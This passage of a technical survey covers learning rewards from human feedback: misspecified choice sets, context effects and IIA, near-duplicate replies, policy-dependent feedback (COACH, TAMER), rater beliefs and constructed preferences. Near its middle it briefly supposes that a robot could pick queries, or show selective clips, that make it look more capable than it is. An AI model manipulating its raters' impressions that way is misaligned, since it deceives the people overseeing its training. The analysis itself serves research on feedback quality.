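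They sorted such errors by whether the person had considered the best option and by how the set of options the robot assumed differed from the real one. They then simulated 24 cases of each class, in which a robot observed one route across a grid containing lava and a goal. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right set of options.

| Did the person consider the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
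|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing, others wrongly added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some options missing, others wrongly added | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so a typical error did no damage. A few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, account for the high mean in the last row.

Assuming too many options helped slightly when the person had considered the best one. The person would have made the same choice from the longer list, so the robot was still correct to infer that they preferred it to the options they hadn't considered. Freedman and colleagues prove that the losses from assuming too few options and the gains from assuming too many cancel on average, if the robot is as likely to mistake one set of options for another as the reverse.

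The worst cases arise when the person picks the better of two bad options and the robot compares that choice only with good ones. Suppose a person dislikes lava and can think of only two routes, which cross 6 and 7 squares of it. The person demonstrates the route with 6. The robot starts with even odds on whether the person likes or dislikes lava, at one point of reward per square either way. If the robot uses the right options, the formula (with β = 1) makes it 73% sure that the person dislikes lava. But if it assumes that the options were routes with 6, 2 and 0 squares, the person seems to have picked the most lava available, and the robot becomes 99.8% sure that the person likes it. In a similar simulated case, the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava, when the person actually wanted to avoid both.

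A plausible human habit can do similar damage. People tend to read "goal" as "end", so in another test the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It therefore treated the person's choice of a long route through lava as a deliberate rejection of the safer one, and its regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot assume a large set of options when in doubt. If the person considered at least two options and the robot's set includes them all, that set contains something worse than the person's choice, so the robot can't treat the choice as the worst available. This protection fails in their opening example because the peanut shopper considered only one option.

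Later work on inaccurate models of people is more hopeful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but in its experiments the reward error fell consistently as the model came closer to real behavior. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) deals with people who are mistaken about what the robot can do. It simulates two people with the same goals, one of whom believes the robot can move through walls. It recovers the same reward function from both by assuming that they judge an unfinished route partly by where they believe it will lead.

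### Context effects in one person's choices

In the pet example, no individual violates IIA. A dog lover picks "dog" from either list and a cat lover never does, so the odds shift only in the average over people. But a single person's choices can also violate IIA. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two effects well known in marketing. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. In the compromise effect, more people choose an existing option when a new one makes it look like a middle course. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists irrelevant alternatives, framing and order among the things that influence choices.

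*DeepHalo* (2026) presents a neural network model that allows for such effects. It builds on a formula in which the utility of option j in a set S is a base value plus corrections for the other options present, singly, in pairs and so on:

u_j(S) = v_j + Σ over k of v_j({k}) + Σ over pairs k, l of v_j({k, l}) + …

IIA is the special case in which every correction is zero. A negative correction for a single similar option makes near-duplicates compete with each other. A positive correction for a pair of extremes produces the compromise effect. In the pet example, lowering the utilities of "cat" and "feline" by ln 2 each when both are present gives the realistic split of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But an option's utility now depends on the set it appears in, so somebody has to decide which utility a chatbot should maximize.

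Dropping IIA also doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce every effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyzes a rule that ranks options on each attribute, such as price and quality, and scores them by a weighted sum of points for each rank. The rule produces the attraction effect, because a decoy improves its target's rank on one attribute, but it can't produce the compromise effect. If first, second and third place get 2, 1 and 0 points and the weights sum to one, an option that comes second on both attributes scores 1. The two extremes' scores add up to 2, so at least one of them scores as high as the middle option or higher.

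Economists have had alternatives to the plain logit model since the 1970s. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions the nested logit, which could group "cat" with "feline" so that they compete mainly with each other, and the mixed logit, which lets preferences vary between people. Tang and Feng developed a general method that can use many such models to train language models on choices from longer lists. They tested the multinomial logit and a model based on rankings, and both beat the usual pairwise methods on three open language models.

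Neither of the two tested models would fix the example with three detailed replies. The multinomial logit caused the reversal. The ranking model's penalty grows with the number of displayed replies that score higher than the chosen one. That number averages 1.2 if the brief reply scores highest and 1.8 if it scores lowest, so the fitted model still ranks the brief reply first.

People may also choose options from a list that they would reject on reflection. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) uses an economic theory in which people first choose a menu and then choose from it under temptation. A dieter might pick cake over salad when both are offered, yet prefer a menu with only salad. Milli shows that comparisons between whole menus are enough to recover what such people wanted before they were tempted, while choices from menus are not. For n items, this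 takes on the order of n² log n menu comparisons.

### Near-duplicates in a mixed population

When raters disagree, near-duplicate replies can distort the learned reward even if every query compares only two replies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* using an earlier result by Siththaranjan and colleagues. A Bradley–Terry fit to pooled answers ranks each reply by its average win rate against all the others in the dataset. Adding copies of one reply therefore favors the replies that beat it most often.

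Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the effect of near-copies with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, descriptions that focused on romance got the highest average reward. After near-copies were added to the dataset, descriptions that focused on art did, although the raters' tastes were the same. The researchers propose giving each reply a weight that shrinks as the number of similar replies grows, so that a reply and its near-copy together have roughly the weight that one of them had before. They prove that this makes the fit robust to near-copies, and in the Paris test the rewards stayed almost the same. The proof assumes many comparisons for every pair of replies, and they leave open how common harmful near-copies are in practice.

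They also prove that no method, including reweighting, can always recover the average reward of two raters from their answers about two replies, even with unlimited answers. For example, if both raters score the first reply 1.1 points higher, they choose it 75% of the time. If one rater scores it 20 points higher and the other is indifferent, they also choose it 75% of the time overall, but the average difference is 10 points instead of 1.1.

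Whether "cat" and "feline" count as separate options also depends on the reward model. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable error into a part that comes from treating different replies as the same and a part that comes from pooled preferences that no single scale can fit, such as majorities that form a cycle. A more detailed internal representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because the scale then has to rank more replies separately. In their experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Dong and colleagues also describe work by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who reweight the Bradley–Terry fit so that it respects unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities, and analyze its robustness to near-copies.

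### What the trained chatbot does when an option is added

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) examines the single policy that training produces from many people's answers. In its example, two people prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so standard RLHF trains a chatbot to answer "blue". Green is then added as an option. The first two people rank the colors red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but red now has 7 wins over all pairwise comparisons, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red gets the highest reward.

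One test of this used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and 2,048 synthetic comparisons. The chatbot trained by RLHF answered "blue" almost every time when there were two colors and "red" almost every time when there were three. Every query was a pair in both cases, so the change came from which pairs the dataset contained, not from longer lists. A system that chooses its own queries could therefore change which answer wins even if raters' opinions stayed the same.

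Xu and colleagues criticize RLHF for assuming IIA, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize it for violating IIA. An appendix to the later paper explains that they use the name for different properties. Xu and colleagues mean that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are shown. The reward model's formula guarantees this. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mean a condition from voting theory that the trained policy violates, under which a group's choice between two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

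Their remedy is a voting rule called the maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over options. An option drawn from it wins, on average, at least as many votes as it loses against an option drawn from any other distribution. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to produce replies that raters prefer to those of any rival policy, approximates this rule. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) presents Nash learning as an existing alternative to RLHF for people with diverse preferences. In the Gemma test, a chatbot trained by a related method answered "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the majorities formed a cycle, it gave each color about a third of the time, while the chatbot trained by RLHF arbitrarily settled on green.

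Someone who values compromise could defend choosing "red", since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank blue last. The failure may also be rarer in practice than in the test. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if only one rater labels each comparison, and developers often generate fresh replies for each query. The maximal lottery also takes the share of people who prefer one option to another as given. If a rater's choice between red and blue depends on which other options are shown, that share also depends on the query, and changing the voting rule won't remove that dependence.

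## Answers that depend on how the learner behaves

A rater can also answer the same query differently because the learner has changed. A piano teacher who praises a beginner for getting through a piece may frown when an advanced student plays it the same way. This is called policy-dependent feedback because the rater's response to an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. The teacher's idea of a good performance is the same both times, so the different responses don't reflect a lasting change in preferences.

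### Training a virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used a virtual dog to test whether people's feedback depends on how the learner behaves. Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step they moved a slider labeled from electric shocks and scolding to praise and treats. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50.

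The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the best route. Each dog made three preprogrammed runs. In the first two it behaved as described. In the third every dog took the detour, so on the first step all participants were judging the same action in the same place.

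| The dog's earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback after a bad dog differed significantly from feedback in each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. This difference rules out a response model in which feedback depends only on the action and the situation, plus random error. It also rules out fatigue. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which could mean that they get tired. In this experiment, all the trainers had completed the same number of runs, and the average feedback still changed sign.

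The experiment doesn't establish what people compare the dog's behavior with. If they compared it only with the dog's own past behavior, an alright dog that repeated itself should have received feedback near zero, and a good dog that got worse should have received the harshest feedback. Instead, the alright dog received clearly negative feedback, and the good dog received nothing harsher. Participants may also have compared the dog's route with the ideal one. Or they may have been punishing disobedience, because the alright dog took the same detour a third time regardless of how they had responded to the first two.

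### Feedback relative to current behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the learner takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected total if the learner also uses its current policy to choose the first action, so it is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the learner picks each action. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the learner's average choice in that situation.

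Suppose there are three actions with Q values of 0, 5 and 10, and the learner never returns to this situation, so how it tends to act here doesn't affect those values.

| What the learner does now | V | Feedback for the worst action | Feedback for the middle action | Feedback for the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Worst or middle, equally often | 2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
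| Always the middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Middle or best, equally often | 7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The trainer gives the middle action +5 if the learner always picks the worst action and −5 if it always picks the best. MacGlashan and colleagues see this as good teaching because the learner always has a direction in which to improve. Praise for the best action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback. Larger improvements also earn more praise, which shows the learner what matters most.

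Neighboring actions are 5 points apart in every row, so a rater who compares two of these actions side by side gives the same answer at every stage of training. If the rater scores them one at a time instead, the scores change as training proceeds.

### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for this kind of feedback, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After feedback f on an action, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

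Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more probable, negative feedback makes it less probable, and zero changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from gaining ground merely because they come up more often.

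Averaging the update over the learner's possible actions shows why this works. Each action occurs with probability π(s, a), which cancels the division and leaves the sum of f × ∇π(s, a). If f is the advantage, Q − V, then V(s) multiplies the sum of all the ∇π(s, a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. This leaves the sum of Q(s, a) × ∇π(s, a), which is the direction that increases expected reward. COACH therefore converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

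Any standard of comparison cancels in the same way if it is the same for every action in a given situation. So it doesn't matter much whether the dog trainers compared each step with the dog's past behavior, the ideal route or a mixture of the two.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an earlier method by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) classes TAMER as policy-independent because TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed ideal policy.

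When a trainer's feedback depends on how the learner behaves, a robot can unlearn what its trainer has just praised. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they first trained it to stay for the ball, with many rapid rewards, and then to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once more for staying, it moved forward.

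Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 10 for staying and 6 for moving forward. It then treats a single reward of 1 for staying as evidence that staying is worth only 1. If the prediction for staying moves halfway towards 1, it drops to 5.5, which is below the prediction for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more probable.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviors in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three and failed at the two that the trainer taught by combining earlier lessons. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used shrinking rewards. The researchers also constructed the unlearning scenario to show the problem, and didn't measure how often ordinary trainers would cause it.

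In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues are less sure that TAMER fails. The best action has the highest advantage at every stage, as each row of the table above illustrates, so TAMER would choose correctly if its predictions kept up with the trainer's changing feedback. It can choose wrongly when it compares an old score for one action with a new score for another. TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in their simulated grid, but they cite other experiments in which it did well and treat the question as unsettled.

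Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if trainers instead reward the immediate result of each action, or simply mark it right or wrong. This happens because COACH ignores discounting, the rule that later rewards count for less. In one of their examples, a learner that discounts later rewards only slightly should go left for a total reward of about 14, and one that discounts them heavily should go right for about 10. COACH goes left in both cases. They prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three kinds of feedback, so a designer doesn't have to know which kind a trainer will give.

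### Scores that drift during a session

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analyzed longer sessions than the dog experiment's three short runs. Fifty people watched agents learn three computer games and continuously scored them for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen plotted short clips of play so that similar clips lay close together, and found that neighboring clips often had very different scores. The pattern was clear in two games that require exploration and weaker in a bowling game.

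Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, since people may reward an agent for exploring at first and later penalize it for not heading to the goal, which would be policy-dependent feedback. However, their plots don't show when people gave each score, so lapses of attention could produce the same plots.

Their remedy is to compare only clips from the same five-second window, assuming that the evaluator's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window holds ten clips, which make 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins, or the two tie if their scores differ by less than 5% of the range. A Bradley–Terry model then learns a reward function from the pairs. This beat learning directly from the scores when the evaluators gave high-quality feedback. A version that pooled many evaluators' reward models also worked with less reliable feedback, and in the harder games it beat reward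 functions written by experts. The method discards every direct comparison between early and late play, including the information that the agent has improved.

### What queries reveal about the learner

Raters also judge a learner by the queries it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. One query that is very informative for the robot compares a motion that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and doesn't. The person watching concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking.

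Habibian and colleagues model this inference with Bayes' rule. Let z summarize what the robot has learned, as the average and the spread of each feature of the behavior it would now choose. For example, z might say that the robot always stacks the dishes but carries them at widely varying heights. The person's belief after the last k queries is

P(z | Q₁, …, Q_k) ∝ P(z) × Π exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

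where μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and the spread of the same features across the options in a query, and Π multiplies the terms for the k queries. In effect, the person expects a query to look like a sample of the robot's learned behavior. Because people forget, the model has bounded memory and ignores anything before the last k queries.

Suppose the person thinks the robot is equally likely to be sure or unsure about stacking. If it is sure, its motions have an average distance of 0 from the stack and a spread of 0. If it is unsure, both values are 0.5. The two hypotheses make the same prediction about height. A query with one motion at distance 0 and another at distance 1 has an average and a spread of 0.5, so it fits "unsure" exactly and fits "sure" with a weight of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. One such query raises the probability of "unsure" to 62%, and three raise it to 82%. If k is 3,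 three later queries in which both motions stack the dishes replace the misleading ones in the person's memory and lower the probability to 18%.

The proposed robot picks queries that both inform it and raise the person's belief in the true z. In an online survey, 50 people watched queries chosen only to reveal which preferences a robot was unsure about, and they correctly identified those preferences. Habibian and colleagues then ran two in-person studies with ten participants each. In one, the proposed robot learned about as well as a robot that asked purely informative queries, and participants found its queries easier to answer. In the other, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot at any point within twelve queries. The robots were usually ready after two to four queries. Participants deployed the proposed robot after about six, but they never trusted the purely informative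 robot enough to deploy it, so they answered all twelve of its queries.

A rater's impression of the learner can therefore determine how many answers the learner gets. These studies don't show whether it also changes the answers. In the simulations, the impression doesn't affect the answers, because the simulated people update their beliefs about the robot but choose between motions only by their own fixed preferences.

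### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this on people in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a rater who compares clips of the two roads needs some idea of how well the car will drive after training.

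The response model keeps the Bradley–Terry form but replaces each clip's reward with the sum of the advantages of its actions. The rater calculates these advantages for the policy they believe the trained agent will follow. Suppose a risky move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, while a safe move is worth 0. A rater who expects the agent to win 90% of the time values the risky move at 0.8. If the agent will really win only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth −0.2, and the rater has recommended the worse move.

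Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in an idealized case with error-free answers, a rater who misjudges the value of one action by δ reduces the trained agent's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times the rater's error.

In another experiment, simulated raters judged an agent that crosses a grid near a cliff and makes a fixed share of its moves at random. The table shows the average total reward after training.

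| Random moves the rater assumed | None in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. But assuming a perfect agent was never more than about 1.1 points worse than the best belief, while underrating a perfect agent was at least 4.4 points worse. In this test, overrating the agent did less harm than underrating it, though the cliff example might suggest the opposite.

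In the human study, participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. The analysis included 46 people per group and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

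People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they are less cautious. The control group did not differ significantly from either group.

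A crash video could also make people think about danger in general, without changing their opinion of this car. To check, the researchers asked both groups of video viewers which skills the car still needed, and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The replies from people who had seen the crashes scored lower. This supports the explanation that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but someone thinking about accidents might also list more safety skills.

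### Beliefs about what the agent did

A rater can also be wrong about what has already happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes interpreting each answer as a judgment of the behavior the rater believes took place. The model describes behavior by a list of features, and the rater's reward function gives each feature a weight. The rater's score for a clip is the weighted sum of the features the rater believes are present, while the clip's true value is the weighted sum of the features actually present.

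Suppose a rater scores two programs that both work and both contain a security hole. The rater notices the hole in the first program and gives it −2, but misses the hole in the second and gives it 3. A system that assumes the rater saw everything has two conflicting scores for the same features, and might settle on their average, 0.5. A system with the right model of the rater's beliefs gets two equations:

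- working + hole = −2
- working = 3

The hole therefore has a weight of −5, and the true value of the second program is also −2. The rater never contradicted themselves.

If the rater had seen only the second program, no amount of feedback on it would reveal the weight of the hole, and the system could even assign holes a positive weight. The paper calls a belief model complete if the features that raters believe they have seen are varied enough to determine the value of all real behavior. A designer can replace the exact model of the rater's beliefs with any complete model that can represent everything the exact one can. The paper suggests building one from large pretrained AI models. This may be hardest in the cases that matter most, because the builder needs to know which flaws people overlook.

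### A useful signal or an error

Policy-dependent feedback is an error only if the learner doesn't account for the policy. In the example with three actions, the middle one earned +5 when V was 0 and −5 when V was 10, so adding V back gives 5 both times. A system that recorded its policy with each answer could in principle make this correction, though the dog experiment suggests that people don't compare actions only with the learner's current behavior. COACH avoids the problem by using each answer immediately, before the policy changes.

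If a designer stores scores and fits one reward function to all of them, praise for a weak early model looks like praise for the behavior itself. Asking raters to compare two options removes the effect of any standard that applies equally to both, but the rater's beliefs about what the agent did or will do can still matter, because they can favor one option over the other.

When such beliefs are accurate, they improve the answers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits and regularly showing them clips of its current behavior during training. They add that the clips must be representative, because leaving out the agent's failures would be manipulation. The same risk exists when a robot chooses its own queries. Habibian and colleagues' robot is rewarded for choosing queries that lead people to believe the true z. If a designer replaced the true z with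 a flattering one, the same formula would select queries that make the robot look more capable than it is.

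## Answers that depend on how the question is put

A rater's answer can depend on the wording, format or order of the question, even when the options and the learner stay the same. Psychologists explain many of these effects by arguing that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they form one while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

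### Preferences formed while answering

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each on a scale. Slovic argued in 1995 that people do not have a complete ranking of their options before they are asked. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the ratings used to train chatbots.

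An example with invented numbers shows how a reversal can arise. A rater judges two chatbot replies by their accuracy and detail. Seeing them side by side, the rater notices that they contradict each other on a fact, and so gives accuracy a weight of 0.7. When the rater sees one reply at a time, errors are harder to spot and detail stands out, so the rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.4.

| | Accuracy | Detail | Value in a direct choice | Value when scored alone |
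|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 8 | 4 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 |
| Reply B | 5 | 9 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4 |

Suppose a rater picks A when asked to choose between A and B, but gives B the higher score when asked to rate them. No reward function can put A above B and B above A, so a system that pooled the two answers would have to treat one of them as a mistake. The rater might also answer each question consistently, so that repeating either one would not reveal the conflict.

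Framing has a similar effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Position also affects choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason.

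### Constructed preferences, non-attitudes and artifacts

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from three other things that can produce an answer. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Recommended treatment |
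|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
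| Measurement artifact | A failure to read or understand the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

In their notation, a rater's preference between two options can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means the rater has none. The Bradley–Terry model has no equivalent of ∅. If a rater picks each of two replies half the time, the model gives both the same reward, whether the rater finds them equally good or has no view.

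Raters can also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating or rewording the questions would not necessarily expose the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups treat the same item differently.

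### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were.

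Both figures include differences that are not contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had matching replies as well as matching prompts, and a rater can reasonably give different replies different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, four of which contained different requests. In one of these pairs, the first prompt was about how a school records grades and the second was about what personal details it records. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the second prompt as more harmful.

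The strictest test used 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based these judgments partly on content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that studying only inconsistent scores can't show how common each type is.

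Three of the PluriHarms pairs made essentially the same request in different words, which makes them a better test of framing.

| Request | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

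Many individuals rated the app prompts very differently, but the differences almost canceled out in the average. This could be ordinary noise in how people use a 100-point scale, which the study did not measure because nobody rated the same wording twice. The reactor prompts are stronger evidence of framing because the average rating fell by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove a shift like that. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, which a rater might not consider equally dangerous.

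### Majority labels that flip

A further analysis of PluriHarms produced the most striking numbers in the paper. Ghafouri and colleagues had language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores, of the same size.

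A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than those with above-median ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated majority votes by five randomly chosen raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most scores exceeded 50. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

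This ratio does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 has a ratio of zero. A rater who gives 10 to a question about public information and 90 to a request for a stranger's address would have a high ratio, even if both judgments were settled and sensible. Raters who consider almost everything in a theme harmful will therefore tend to look consistent, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

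The flipped labels therefore show that the result depends on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the excluded raters had unstable preferences. An appendix reports that labels flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters was kept, and on 11 when only the less consistent half was. It doesn't give the total number of prompts, so it is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

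### When a 75% choice rate is a weak preference

Variable answers can still be useful. In random utility theory, which underlies the Bradley–Terry model, each option has a fixed value plus a random part that changes each time. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, A's reward is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. On this view, the rater has a weak preference for A, and a system can learn from it without knowing why the other 25% of answers differed.

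Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that the same 75% can come from something a model shouldn't learn. Suppose a rater has no preference between the replies and always clicks the first one. If A comes first in 75% of the queries, the rater picks A 75% of the time, and the fitted difference is again 1.1.

Random ordering would reveal this habit, because the rater would then pick A only half the time. More elaborate noise models can also include a term for position or for each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the types of answer need different treatment, not just extra parameters in one noise model. But an extra parameter may be enough for effects that the designer has recorded and varied. Distinguishing a weak preference from a habit is hardest when each rater sees each query once, in one form,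 because even a sophisticated model then has little evidence to separate them.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest building checks into the data. In their example, a 10,000-rating project that costs $5,000 could repeat 5% of its questions for another $250. Reworded questions would cost more, mainly because someone has to write versions that are equivalent.

### Swapped choices that raters do not notice

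Wu tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a new page that showed only one reply, labeled as their choice. In four of the 20 trials, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps. One of Wu's participants chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

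Wu takes such results as evidence against the assumption that preferences are stable. But someone with a stable preference, such as a settled liking for short answers, could still miss a swap. To notice it, they would have to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, and trust that memory over what the page shows. They could show a stable preference just by making the same choice when they see both texts again. Wu didn't repeat the comparisons, and lists doing so as future work.

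The written explanations also complicate the picture.

| What the explanation reflected | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The participant said the reply was the wrong one | 9% |
| Content of the reply the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| Content of the swapped reply | 21% |
| Only general praise or comment | 35.5% |

More of the explanations matched the original choice than the substitute, so many participants seem to have remembered something about what they had picked. Some may have noticed the swap but said nothing, since nine participants who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and stay silent affect the training data in the same way as people who don't notice it. That would be true if a real platform swapped people's choices and recorded the substitutes. In an ordinary rating task,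 the system stores the original click, and nothing in this experiment shows that those clicks were wrong.

In earlier studies that Wu cites, researchers swapped people's choices of faces, and the false choices influenced what the same people chose later. This is more worrying in one respect, because it suggests that telling people what they prefer can change their preferences. But it doesn't show that they had no preference beforehand.

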